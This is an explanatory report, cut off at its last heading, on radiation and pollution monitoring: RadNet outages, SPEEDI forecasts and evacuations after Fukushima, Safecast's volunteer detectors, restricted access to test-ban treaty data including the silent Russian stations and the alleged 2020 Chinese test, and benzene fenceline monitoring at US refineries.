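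The mayor of Middletown, the largest town nearby, credited the programme with calming people during the venting, and Baratta and colleagues judged it a success. They had helped to run it, so their verdict deserves some caution, though they do report problems. Instruments often failed, and some news outlets ignored the results because they already had figures from the government and the utility. The programme was also less independent than it may have looked to residents, because public bodies chose the instruments, paid for them and checked the readings. But the volunteers took the measurements themselves and posted them before the state saw them, so officials could not have changed a figure unnoticed. The arrangement suited a planned two-week release, but it would have been much harder to keep going for decades, with a daily chart and nothing to find. Nuclear Monitor's *Monitoring local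 radiation monitoring in the US* (1990) reported that 15 homeowners downwind of the plant had set up their own network, an idea that volunteers in Japan took much further after 2011.

### How RadNet fell into disrepair

Public agencies also struggle in years without an emergency. EPA's radiation network, RadNet, grew out of a 1956 system for monitoring fallout from nuclear bomb tests. EPA decided to modernise the network after the September 2001 attacks and installed its first near-real-time monitor in 2006. On paper, EPA gave RadNet high priority, classing it as critical infrastructure and ranking it fourth among the assets it had to protect.

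A fifth of EPA's radiation monitors were out of service when the Fukushima accident began, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in EPA's Management of the Radiation Network System Demand Attention* (2012). The audit also describes the contracting and supply problems behind the outages. EPA had separate contracts for building the monitors, repairing them and supplying spare parts. The parts were proprietary, so EPA had to buy them from the company that built the monitors. When parts ran short, EPA took them from new monitors still under construction, which Yehle (2012), in *EPA*, calls "cannibalizing". Two monitors, in Texas and North Carolina, had been out of service for more than a year, according to McMahon.

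After months of delay, the contractor had repaired all of EPA's broken radiation monitors by 8 April 2011, four weeks after the Fukushima accident. Money and parts had been short, but the speed of the repairs suggests that inattention had caused more of the delay. The Inspector General had already criticised EPA's management of the network in 2006 and 2009, so the agency had reason to expect problems.

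EPA replied that RadNet had supplied enough data to determine radiation levels in the weeks after Fukushima. That is plausible, because the fallout had crossed an ocean and spread over a continent, and 99 working monitors could follow it well enough. In an accident at an American plant, however, the only monitor downwind might be broken. The unchanged filters were a problem even for distant fallout, because the live sensors miss faint traces that a laboratory can find on a filter, as with the ruthenium over Europe in 2017. EPA accepted most of the audit's recommendations but at first resisted one to measure how often operators changed the filters.

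The pressure had some effect. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2014), EPA had reported seven of the eight recommendations as complete by January 2014. McMahon reports that 92.9% of monitors were in service in 2013. EPA had meant to finish the network in the 2009 fiscal year but reached the planned 134 monitors only in 2014.

Little information is available about RadNet's present condition. EPA's *History of RadNet*, last updated in December 2025, ends with the installation of the 140th monitor in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in autumn 2018, as does the copy that EPA archived in January 2021. Neither version gives the number of working monitors. A similar count in 2011 would have listed 124 installed monitors without indicating that 25 of them were broken.

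## Radiation monitoring by state and volunteers after Fukushima

Japan also had a data link from its reactors to the government, but it failed on the first day of the accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran on the Pacific coast. Three reactors melted down over the next few days.

The link was meant to supply data to SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information. SPEEDI is a computer model that forecasts where the wind will carry a radioactive plume and what dose people in its path would receive. It needs data on the weather and on how much radioactivity the plant is releasing. A second government system was supposed to supply the release figure from the reactors' instruments.

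A government inquiry traced the failure to relay equipment in a building without an emergency generator. According to the Investigation Committee's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, TEPCO tried to connect the relay to a backup battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short, and four months later the battery was still not connected. The battery might have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's data line failed sooner than that.

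### Forecasts without a release figure

Every hour from four o'clock that afternoon, the staff who ran SPEEDI calculated where radioactive material from the plant would go, assuming a release of one becquerel an hour, as Chino describes in *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Each forecast covered the next two hours over an area of 25 by 25 kilometres.

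With the release rate set to one, the map contains only dilution factors, the kind researchers later used to trace the 2017 ruthenium release. If the plant is actually releasing 10¹⁵ becquerels an hour, every value on the map is too low by a factor of 10¹⁵, but the plume still covers the same villages. The forecast can therefore show where a plume would go and when, but not the dose or whether the plant is releasing anything.

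The results went to the science ministry, the nuclear regulator of the time and other official bodies. Some of these bodies also ordered special runs. By 13:42 on 12 March, the regulator's emergency centre had a forecast for the planned venting of reactor 1, and it correctly showed the release moving north-west. At 6:51 on 15 March, after the sound of an explosion at the plant, the centre received a map showing that iodine would again settle mainly in the north-west over the next 24 hours. But the Investigation Committee found that none of the bodies used the hourly forecasts to plan an evacuation or considered publishing them, because the maps showed no actual doses.

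The mayor of Namie, a town north-west of the plant, had to decide on evacuation without the hourly forecasts. On the morning of 15 March he ordered residents to move inland to the city of Nihonmatsu. The forecasts showed the plume blowing west to north-west from one that afternoon until two the next morning. The committee concluded that residents who left at about three in the afternoon or later had probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. That evening a ministry monitoring car measured 330 µSv/h in Namie. At that rate, anyone outdoors would have received one millisievert, the usual annual limit for the public, in about three hours.

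The ministry had used SPEEDI to decide where to measure. At 2:32 that morning, the local emergency centre had received a forecast that radiation would rise first south of the plant and then north-west of it by evening. According to the ministry's report, cited by Chino, SPEEDI enabled a team to reach the contaminated area at once. Officials trusted the forecast enough to direct their own staff, but nobody used it to advise residents.

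Publication took more than seven weeks. Reporters asked the ministry for the forecasts on 15 March. The next day the ministry decided that the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, was now responsible for running SPEEDI and publishing its results, but the commission did not understand that it had taken over the system. By mid-April officials had nearly agreed to give the hourly forecasts to anyone who requested them under the information disclosure law, but they wanted to withhold the runs that assumed other radioactive releases, which they thought would confuse people. On 25 April, after critical press reports, the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, ordered the publication of all the results, and the last were online by 3 May.

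### Hardly any measurements

Stations built to detect nuclear tests tracked the plume across the world, but officials had almost no radiation readings from around the plant. NAIIC, the commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the accident, found that only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts was still working. Fukushima Prefecture (2023) counts 23 posts and reports that all failed, with four washed away by the tsunami. But several must have kept recording, because the prefecture published their readings in September 2012. One had registered 1,590 µSv/h at 3 p.m. on 12 March, half an hour before the first reactor building exploded. The portable posts depended on the mobile phone network and were unusable until 15 March, and a monitoring vehicle had run out of fuel.

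An attempt to measure radiation from the air also failed. On 12 March a military helicopter landed at a sports park in northern Japan to pick up monitoring staff, waited ten minutes and left. The staff arrived by half past two, more than an hour after it had gone. The crew had no working radio link to their headquarters, and the two sides later gave different accounts of the meeting time. The ministry made its first survey flight on 25 March.

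By then the US Department of Energy had mapped the fallout in its own aerial survey, flown from 17 to 20 March. It passed the results to two Japanese agencies through the foreign ministry. Nobody forwarded them to the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was responsible for evaluating radiation data, until the science ministry noticed the omission on 21 March. The Americans had reportedly asked Japan to keep the map confidential, but published it around 22 March at Japan's request. The survey detected the fallout independently of TEPCO, but at least two days too late to help Namie's evacuees.

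### Could the forecasts have helped?

In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the government's committee argued that local authorities and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave if they had seen the forecasts. On 15 March they might have stayed indoors overnight and left after seven the next morning, when, according to the model, the plume was blowing out to sea.

NAIIC disagreed, finding that without emission data SPEEDI was neither accurate nor reliable enough to draw evacuation zones. It also defended the government against the popular accusation that officials had withheld an estimate of the contamination during the worst days. The Nuclear Safety Commission had worked out that estimate, published on 23 March, backwards from later measurements. The defence is fair for that estimate but does not cover the hourly forecasts, which had existed since the first afternoon.

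Chino compared the forecasts with the readings that the prefecture later recovered from its monitoring posts. On 12, 15 and 16 March the model predicted the plume's movement roughly correctly, though usually one to three hours late. It failed on the nearly windless mornings of 12 and 13 March, when radiation rose slightly in several directions at once. Chino worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, so he is not a neutral judge. But the forecasts and readings are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

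The wind kept turning on the afternoon of 12 March, so an error of two or three hours would have ruined a forecast. On 15 March the model showed the plume blowing inland for about 13 hours, so the advice to wait until morning would probably still have been sound despite such an error. The committee therefore seems right about the timing of departures on that day. NAIIC has the better argument about zones, because drawing a boundary requires knowing the actual dose, and moving people on the basis of a bad forecast can kill them. It counted 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes who died in March 2011 from complications of the evacuation.

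Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), agreed with NAIIC and decided in 2014 to base protective measures on the state of the plant and on measurements instead of SPEEDI. But NAIIC also points out that the government knew from 23 March about the contaminated areas outside the evacuation zone and took another month to evacuate them.

The commission did put the estimate of 23 March to one practical use, choosing where to test children's thyroid glands for radioactive iodine. Between 26 and 30 March officials tested children in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate, and found none above the screening level.

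### The posts in the schoolyards

After the accident the state installed radiation sensors in places where children spend time, such as schools and parks. By the NRA's count, there were about 3,000 in March 2018. The NRA operates these real-time posts, which show their readings to passers-by on a digital display, and also publishes the readings online. About 600 transportable posts cover the whole prefecture on a grid, with one in each 5 by 5 kilometre square, or 10 by 10 in the western region of Aizu. Another team measures about 5,600 fixed points by hand once a year.

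The real-time network was built in a hurry. The volunteer group Safecast wrote in its *Open Letter Regarding Decommissioning Sensors in Fukushima* that Fujitsu had only 75 days to build the data system, and that some areas ended up with many redundant posts and others with too few. The Japan Times (2018) reported nearly 4,000 malfunctions since installation and repair costs of ¥500 million a year. That works out to a little over one malfunction per post, and about ¥170,000 per post each year.

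On 20 March 2018 the NRA decided to remove about 2,400 of the 3,000 posts by the end of fiscal 2020, starting with those with the lowest readings. It planned to keep the remaining 600 in 12 municipalities near the plant. The NRA reasoned that radiation elsewhere was low and stable, and that the transportable posts and the hand measurements were enough to track it. The Asahi Shimbun's *NRA to remove most dosimeters in Fukushima as radiation drops* gave two motives, to save money and to "alleviate unnecessary concerns".

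Residents and local officials objected, as The Asahi Shimbun reported in *Locals opposed to removal of most dosimeters in Fukushima*. A group of mothers from Aizuwakamatsu petitioned the NRA to leave the posts in place, but the NRA refused. By Safecast's count, 60 to 70% of the local officials whose statements the NRA published opposed the removal to some degree. An official from the city of Koriyama wrote that half the city's residents wanted to keep the posts until TEPCO had dismantled the plant.

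The NRA then held 18 meetings in 15 municipalities between June and November 2018, which 652 people attended in total. At the first, in the town of Tadami, one resident told officials that radiation is invisible, and that people could watch the monitoring posts every day and decide for themselves whether to leave. The resident also worried about an accident at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in the neighbouring prefecture.

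The NRA and many residents wanted the posts for different purposes. The NRA saw them as a way to track the fallout of 2011, and thousands of sensors with steady low readings were more than it needed for that. The residents wanted a warning of the next accident, either during the dismantling of Fukushima Daiichi or at another plant. The NRA argued that it had other posts for that, but people who remembered March 2011 had reason to doubt that officials would pass on the readings in time, whereas they could read a display at the school gate themselves.

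On 29 May 2019 the NRA gave way and decided to keep the posts "for the time being", though it did not change its technical opinion. It intends to thin out the posts where many stand close together, but only with the municipality's agreement and after workers have removed all the contaminated soil stored there. The NRA's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, told reporters that the special reconstruction budget was ending and that he did not know whether there would be money for the posts afterwards.

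The same day, the NRA decided to keep showing readings to three decimal places on its public website. It acknowledged that not every instrument is accurate to the third decimal place, but people were used to that format and the NRA put ease of reading first.

The state still pays for monitoring in Fukushima. The government's budget request for one programme, which includes ground measurements and helicopter surveys, rose from ¥1.12 billion to ¥1.27 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. In May 2023 the prefecture was also running 101 real-time posts of its own in and around the former evacuation zones, and it published readings from 621 points every weekday. A recent count of the state's schoolyard posts is hard to find. Fukushima Prefecture (2026) published readings for 19 May that reached 5.03 µSv/h at a meeting hall in Okuma, one of the two towns where the plant stands. The highest reading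 outside the coastal region around the plant was 0.24 µSv/h.

### Safecast's mobile detectors

Safecast began in the weeks after the accident, when Geiger counters were almost impossible to buy in Japan. Its founders put the few they had into cars, because one moving detector can cover hundreds of places in a day. In mid-April 2011 they drove with a commercial counter connected to an iPhone. Safecast's *20 million!* dates the first purpose-built device, the bGeigie, to 23 April. Volunteers tested it in Tokyo that day and took it to Fukushima the next. The group built three of these, then 34 of a smaller model in June and 36 of another model in October.

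The current model is the bGeigieZen, a compact Geiger counter with a GPS receiver. Safecast publishes the design, so anyone can build or modify one. A volunteer typically fixes the device to the outside of a car, and it records the radiation, time and position every five seconds during the drive, or about every 55 metres at 40 kilometres an hour. The volunteer then uploads the log file to Safecast's website, where a moderator checks it for obvious faults before approving it for the dataset. When several people have driven the same road, comparing their readings shows whether a detector is consistently too high or too low.

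Safecast releases all its data under CC0, a licence that waives the owner's rights as far as the law allows. Anyone can copy, sell or reanalyse the measurements without asking. The European exchange platform, by contrast, leaves copyright with whoever supplied the data, even though governments there must take part.

In August 2026 Safecast's website gave a total of 262,981,568 measurements. The first million took seven months. By 2023, when Safecast published *200 million datapoints!*, the group was adding roughly 25 million a year. If the 2023 and 2026 totals are comparable, growth has since slowed to about 18 million a year. The total is a poor measure of coverage because it mixes mobile readings with those from fixed sensors. A fixed sensor that reported every five minutes would add about 105,000 readings a year, all from the same spot.

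### Comparison with an official survey

Volunteers often assemble Safecast's devices from kits at home, with varying skill, so other researchers have checked the readings. *Validating Safecast Data by Comparisons to a U.S. Department of Energy Fukushima Prefecture Aerial Survey* (Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues, 2017) compared them with the American survey flown after the accident. The two were highly correlated, although the aerial values were generally higher.

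A high correlation means that places with high readings in one dataset also have high readings in the other, but the values themselves may differ. If every volunteer's device read 30% too low, the correlation would be just as high. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Safecast's map correctly shows where contamination is worse, but weaker evidence for the exact dose at any one place.

Some disagreement is also to be expected because the two methods measure different areas. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和7年度福島県及びその近隣県における航空機モニタリングの結果について* (2026) ("Results of airborne monitoring in Fukushima and neighbouring prefectures") describes the government's 2025 survey, in which crewed helicopters flew about 300 metres up. Each reading covered a circle about 600 metres across, or 28 hectares, and would not reveal a contaminated ditch beside a school. Measurements from a car cover the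 road and a strip on either side. Rain washes radioactive caesium off asphalt more easily than off fields, which may be one reason the volunteers' values were lower.

### What volunteers could not do

Safecast gave people detailed readings for their own streets and a way to check the government's figures independently. But its first device was not on the road until six weeks after the accident, long after the plume had crossed Namie. Volunteers who already had detectors in their cars would have been faster, but they would have needed fuel, open roads and a working phone network, all of which were scarce the week of the accident.

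Volunteers could not have measured the release at its source either. On the morning of 15 March, TEPCO recorded 11,930 µSv/h near the plant's main gate, a level at which a volunteer would have received the annual dose limit in five minutes. Even that reading was not enough to determine how much radioactive material was escaping or what was happening inside the reactors.

Coverage depends on where volunteers live and choose to drive. Much of Fukushima is forest without roads, where the helicopter surveys remain the better source. A road that someone measured in 2012 may have no later reading, and nobody is obliged to measure it again.

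The organisation has also struggled to maintain its map. Rob Oudendijk, who works on it, wrote in August 2025 in a discussion titled *You can load the Safecast Map as a layer in QGIS* that the map's data dated from 4 August 2023. McCormick (2025), in *Missing data*, complained that none of his surveys had appeared on it in years, and Oudendijk replied that the map was "still in limbo". The measurements were safe in the database, but residents would not have seen them on the map. Safecast had a new map online by August 2026. Its built-in AI assistant advises users to consult official sources for critical safety decisions.

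When the NRA wanted to remove its posts in 2018, Safecast offered to take them over, claiming that its own fixed sensors were more reliable and cost a fraction as much. The NRA kept the posts, so nobody has tested the claim at that scale. The resident in Tadami who wanted to watch the readings for himself also told officials that the state was responsible for keeping the posts running to the end. Safecast could have supplied the readings, but only a government could order an evacuation and find transport and shelter for evacuees.

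## The nuclear test ban network and its restricted data

The stations that tracked the Fukushima plume around the world belong to the International Monitoring System, which is meant to detect violations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. The system's data go to governments first, and most of the public sees only what a government or the system's staff choose to publish.

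The treaty is still not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to a statement from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, CTBTO (2026). But nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia. The stations run provisionally under a secretariat in Vienna, which had 340 staff in July 2025, according to CTBTO (2025).

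### Stations and their hosts

The network combines four technologies, because a bomb may go off underground, underwater or in the air. The treaty text, in the edition by CTBTO (2023), provides for 321 stations:

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low to hear |
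| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

With 16 laboratories that analyse samples, this makes 337 facilities in 89 countries. By February 2026 CTBTO had certified 307 of them.

The secretariat has authority over the network, but each host state owns and operates the stations on its territory. The host must let the secretariat's staff in to check the equipment. The CTBTO pays to build and run most stations from contributions based on the United Nations scale. For the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request, it mainly pays for upgrades, authentication and data transmission.

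A state that secretly tested a weapon would therefore operate the stations nearest to the explosion. One safeguard is that stations in other countries would also record a large test. Another is that stations add digital signatures and satellite timestamps to their data, as CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes, so the CTBTO in Vienna can tell whether anyone altered the data on the way, although a state could still withhold it.

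### From signal to bulletin

More than 30 gigabytes pass through the system every day. Computers in Vienna first look for signals in each station's data and then work out which signals belong to the same event. For seismic waves, the basic relation is

arrival time = time of the event + travel time to the station

The software searches for the event time and place that best fit the signal arrivals at all the stations. If only a few stations recorded the event, many combinations fit about equally well, so the estimated location is imprecise.

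Member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Analysts then check the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. The bulletin can show where and when an event happened, and often whether it was natural, but vibrations alone cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gases can, but they may take days or weeks to reach a station, and collecting and measuring a sample takes at least two more days.

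The data centre also screens events and marks those that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear events. It does not declare any remaining event a nuclear test. The treaty leaves "final judgements" to the states, which may ask the centre to apply their own screening criteria. This spares the secretariat from having to accuse a member state but is harder on small countries. A government without its own seismologists has an equal right to the data but will probably rely on someone else's interpretation. The CTBTO offers such countries software and training.

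### Who may see the data

Every signatory may have all the data, raw and processed, and in return must keep confidential whatever it receives in confidence under the treaty. In practice, the data are shared fairly widely. In March 2011, according to a CTBTO announcement, 120 member states were using their access, and scientists at more than 1,200 institutions received data.

Researchers can apply for access to the data through a programme described in CTBTO's *vDec*. Access is free, but the applicant must generally be an organisation with an approved project, and all participants must sign a confidentiality contract. No more than three people may request data under the contract. Researchers may publish their findings, but may not publish the raw data or pass it on.

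The underlying policy, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), also requires researchers to submit each publication in advance. Researchers may publish if the secretariat does not object within five working days. They lose access when the contract ends, and even during it they cannot see the screened bulletins. The rules allow much research on subjects such as whales or volcanoes, but they make it harder to check a colleague's work, since anyone who wants the same raw data from CTBTO also needs a contract.

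A host state can avoid these rules by publishing the data from its own stations. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* reports that Australia, Britain and the United States have done this since 2014 for the hydroacoustic stations on their territory, which make up five of the 11 planned for the network.

Two disasters widened access to the network's data. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 230,000 people, and member states then agreed to send seismic and hydroacoustic data to tsunami warning centres in near real time. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* lists 23 centres in 22 countries that receive the data, most recently one in Peru, and reports that it arrives up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources. The formal agreement with UNESCO, the UN body that approves the centres, dates from 2010.

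The second was Fukushima. On 12 March 2011, a station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, began detecting radioactive iodine, caesium and xenon, according to CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response*. Member states received the data every day, but the public did not because CTBTO's mandate to release radiation data covered nuclear tests but not reactor accidents, Butler reported that month in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*. Austria's weather service decided to publish summaries anyway because it believed Austria was entitled to use the data as it liked.

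Butler also quotes Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish researcher with access to the data. De Geer inferred that there had been no large meltdown so far, because the data showed plenty of iodine and caesium but no high levels of zirconium or barium, which evaporate less easily. He was wrong, but it was a reasonable reading of early data, some of which were corrupted because the plume had contaminated filters at the station near Tokyo. Scientists without access could not examine the measurements and argue with him, and De Geer himself wanted the data "totally open".

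On 17 March the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization asked for the data, and CTBTO began to share them. In 2012 CTBTO formally joined the committee that coordinates international organisations' response to nuclear emergencies. Agencies should therefore need to improvise less in the next accident, though the arrangement doesn't give the public direct access to the measurements.

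### Silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Many American experts suspected that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had blown up. Four of the network's stations detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Any radioactive particles would take longer to reach a station, and the nearest stations that could detect them were Russian.

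Those two stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. According to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019), CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, posted a simulation in which the possible plume reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". A week later two of the five stations that had stopped, Peleduy and Bilibino, were transmitting again and sending their backlog of data.

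Pollack (2019), in *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. A rough version is easy to do. Suppose each station breaks down once a year on average. The chance that it does so in a given period of five days is 5/365, or 1.4%, and the chance that five of the seven do is about

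21 × 0.0137⁵ ≈ 1 in 100 million,

where 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations from seven. This rules out five separate accidents. It does not rule out a shared cause, such as a fault in a network that all five used, for the same reason that rain can set off several radiation probes at once. An order from Moscow would be a shared cause too. Bilibino lies in Russia's Far East, a long way from the plume, so its silence would have hidden little. But the timing at Dubna and Kirov makes an order seem the likelier explanation.

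Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. Both claims had some merit, since the treaty was not in force and bans nuclear explosions, not missile accidents. Russia also told the IAEA that the convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents did not apply, because the site was not a peaceful one.

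The accident became known despite the silence. Russia's weather service soon reported finding four radioactive substances in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, and Pollack notes that they confirmed nuclear fission. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, told reporters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. That is probably true of a nuclear test, or of a release as large as the ruthenium that stations across Europe detected in 2017. A small release might become too diluted to detect before it reached a foreign station.

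Every member state could see the gap in the data, and Zerbo made it public on Twitter. Russia accused CTBTO of meddling by sharing such information. Without Zerbo's posts, people outside governments might not have learned for some time that the stations had stopped sending data.

### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at its Lop Nor test site, in the west of the country. China denied it. On the same day as the allegation, CTBTO (2026) announced that its stations had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. The network can detect tests with yields of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and detected all six tests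 that North Korea has declared.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and had a magnitude of 2.75, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* reports that he relied on data from a treaty network station in Kazakhstan and saw practically no possibility other than a single explosion. He suggested that China might have set it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves.

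CTBTO then said in a second statement that its stations had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

The two statements are compatible, because the network had recorded something too weak to identify. But anyone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the network had recorded nothing, and CTBTO issued the second only after further questions from the media.

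The second statement also gives approximate coordinates for the two events, nearly 60 kilometres apart. If these are right, one explosion cannot have caused both, which would count against Yeaw's reading. But the locations of such weak events may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the distance is not decisive.

Only once the treaty is in force could a state demand an explanation within 48 hours and request an on-site inspection. A single inspection area may be no more than 50 kilometres across, which is too small to include both sets of coordinates. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) considers the dispute hard to settle after so many years without an inspection. It says US intelligence might have misread a conventional explosion, or an experiment without a chain reaction, which the treaty permits.

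### Checking governments with open records

Seismologists have an alternative to the restricted data because universities and geological surveys run their own stations for earthquake research, and many publish the recordings for anyone to download. In August 1997, US officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Academic seismologists placed the seismic event under the Kara Sea, well over 100 kilometres from the test site, and the US government later accepted that it had not been a nuclear test.

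The open records were less helpful for the alleged test in June 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a search of public earthquake catalogues that found no event at the test site. The one earthquake it mentions, of magnitude 4.1, was about 200 kilometres away. But catalogues often leave out events as small as magnitude 2.75, so the lack of an entry does little to rule out a test. Satellite images were also inconclusive.

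The recordings may contain events missing from the catalogues. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed that day's recordings with waveform cross-correlation. This method slides the recorded signal of a known event along a new recording to find matching stretches, and can reveal events too weak for ordinary detection. Other specialists can repeat such an analysis if they can get the recordings, but they cannot do this with US intelligence.

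Governments still have serious reasons to restrict the treaty network's data. Host countries own the stations, and a host might refuse to send data if it expected publication to embarrass it. Radiation measurements can also reveal military secrets. Webb notes that the substances released at Nyonoksa could have helped outsiders understand the weapon. An amateur might also mistake a mining blast for a nuclear test and start a false accusation that the accused state would find hard to disprove.

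The fear of false accusations is the weakest of these reasons. The government that made the 2026 accusation had full access to the data, and secrecy only made the accusation harder for others to assess. Restricting seismic data also protects few secrets, because open stations nearby often record the same waves, though the paper on the hydroacoustic network calls these stations limited substitutes. The case for restricting radionuclide data is stronger, because they can reveal how a weapon works and outsiders have fewer other sources for them. However, people downwind of an accident would want to see radionuclide data most.

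## Benzene monitors at refinery fences

On 6 August 2012 a steel pipe burst at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire. Tests found extensive corrosion in the pipe, according to *In Cooperation with Cal OSHA CSB Releases Technical Report* (2013) from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015) reports that the fire endangered 19 workers and that more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention.

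Five years later, California passed Assembly Bill 1647, *Petroleum refineries* (California Legislature, 2017), which required two sets of monitors for every refinery by 1 January 2020. The refinery runs one set along its fence. The air district, a regional agency that regulates industrial pollution, runs the other in nearby neighbourhoods or hires someone to run it. The refinery pays for both, but shares the cost of the neighbourhood monitors if the district also uses them to watch other polluters. Both sets must measure in real time, and the public must get the data as quickly as possible, "to the extent feasible". Richmond was probably not the only reason for the law, since Al Muratsuchi, who wrote it, represented Torrance, near Los Angeles, where another refinery had an explosion in 2015.

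The national rule has a separate origin. EPA had limited toxic emissions from refineries in 1995 and 2002, and the Clean Air Act required it to review the risk that remained. EPA's *Petroleum Refinery Sector Risk and Technology Review and New Source Performance Standards* (2014) proposed new requirements to deal with that risk. EPA's final rule (2015) completed the review and, among other things, required refineries to measure benzene, which causes cancer, around their boundaries.

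EPA estimates that 85% of the benzene from refineries escapes from tanks, leaky equipment, wastewater and other open sources instead of a stack or vent. These sources are hard to measure one by one, but samplers placed around the refinery's fence can detect the benzene that drifts across it.

### From a sampling tube to a repair

Refineries began sampling in January 2018, though some got an extension to 2019. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) sets out the procedure:

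1. The refinery places small tubes in weather shelters around its boundary. They absorb benzene from the air without a pump.
2. After 14 days it collects the tubes and has them analysed. Each gives one average concentration for the whole period.
3. It subtracts the lowest reading on the fence from the highest. EPA calls the difference Δc ("delta c").
4. Within 45 days of the end of the period, it averages the latest 26 values of Δc, which cover a year, and compares the result with the action level of 9 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).
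5. If the average is too high, the refinery must start looking for the cause within five days. It has 45 days from discovering the problem to identify the cause and make the first repairs.
6. If Δc is still above 9 in the next sampling period, the refinery has 60 days from receiving that result to send EPA and the state a plan with a schedule for further measures. It also owes them a plan if all the repairs will take more than 45 days.

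Take a refinery with 20 periods at a Δc of 6 and six periods at 20. Its annual average is

(20 × 6 + 6 × 20) / 26 ≈ 9.2 µg/m³.

This average is above 9, but the refinery does not have to act, because EPA rounds to one significant figure, so only 9.5 or more counts as an exceedance. EPA's offices disagreed about this until October 2022, when the enforcement office dropped its view that 9.05 was enough. If the six high periods were at 22, the average would be 9.7 and the refinery would have to find the cause.

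With only five periods at 22 and the rest at 6, the average would be 9.1. A refinery whose Δc jumped from 6 to 22 and stayed there would therefore not have to investigate until after 12 weeks of high readings. TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator, encourages refineries to act before they reach the action level, but the federal rule does not require it.

EPA modelled the benzene that refineries had reported emitting, and concluded that no refinery complying with all the existing controls would exceed 9 µg/m³ at its fence. An average above this action level is therefore a sign that something at the refinery may be broken, but the level is not a health limit. Another federal agency estimates that people can breathe 29 µg/m³ for up to two weeks without an appreciable risk of non-cancer harm.

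Subtracting the lowest reading from the highest removes benzene that reaches the whole fence, such as pollution from distant traffic. If the highest sampler shows 14 µg/m³ and the lowest 3, the refinery reports 11. The subtraction cannot remove a neighbouring plant's benzene if it reaches only one side of the site. It can remove some of the refinery's own benzene, because the wind may change direction during the two-week sampling period and carry a little of it to every sampler.

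A two-week sample also conceals short releases. An hour at 1,000 µg/m³ adds only

1,000 / 336 ≈ 3 µg/m³

to a sample that covers 336 hours, and about 0.1 to the annual average. The tube cannot show when that hour occurred or which way the wind was blowing, so the refinery may struggle to find the source. Residents near a fire like the one in Richmond would learn nothing from the tubes while it burned.

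Publication is also slow. Refineries have 45 days after each quarter ends to report their results, and EPA then takes 30 days to review them, according to EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting*. A sample from the first two weeks of January may therefore not appear on EPA's website until mid-June.

### What happened after high readings

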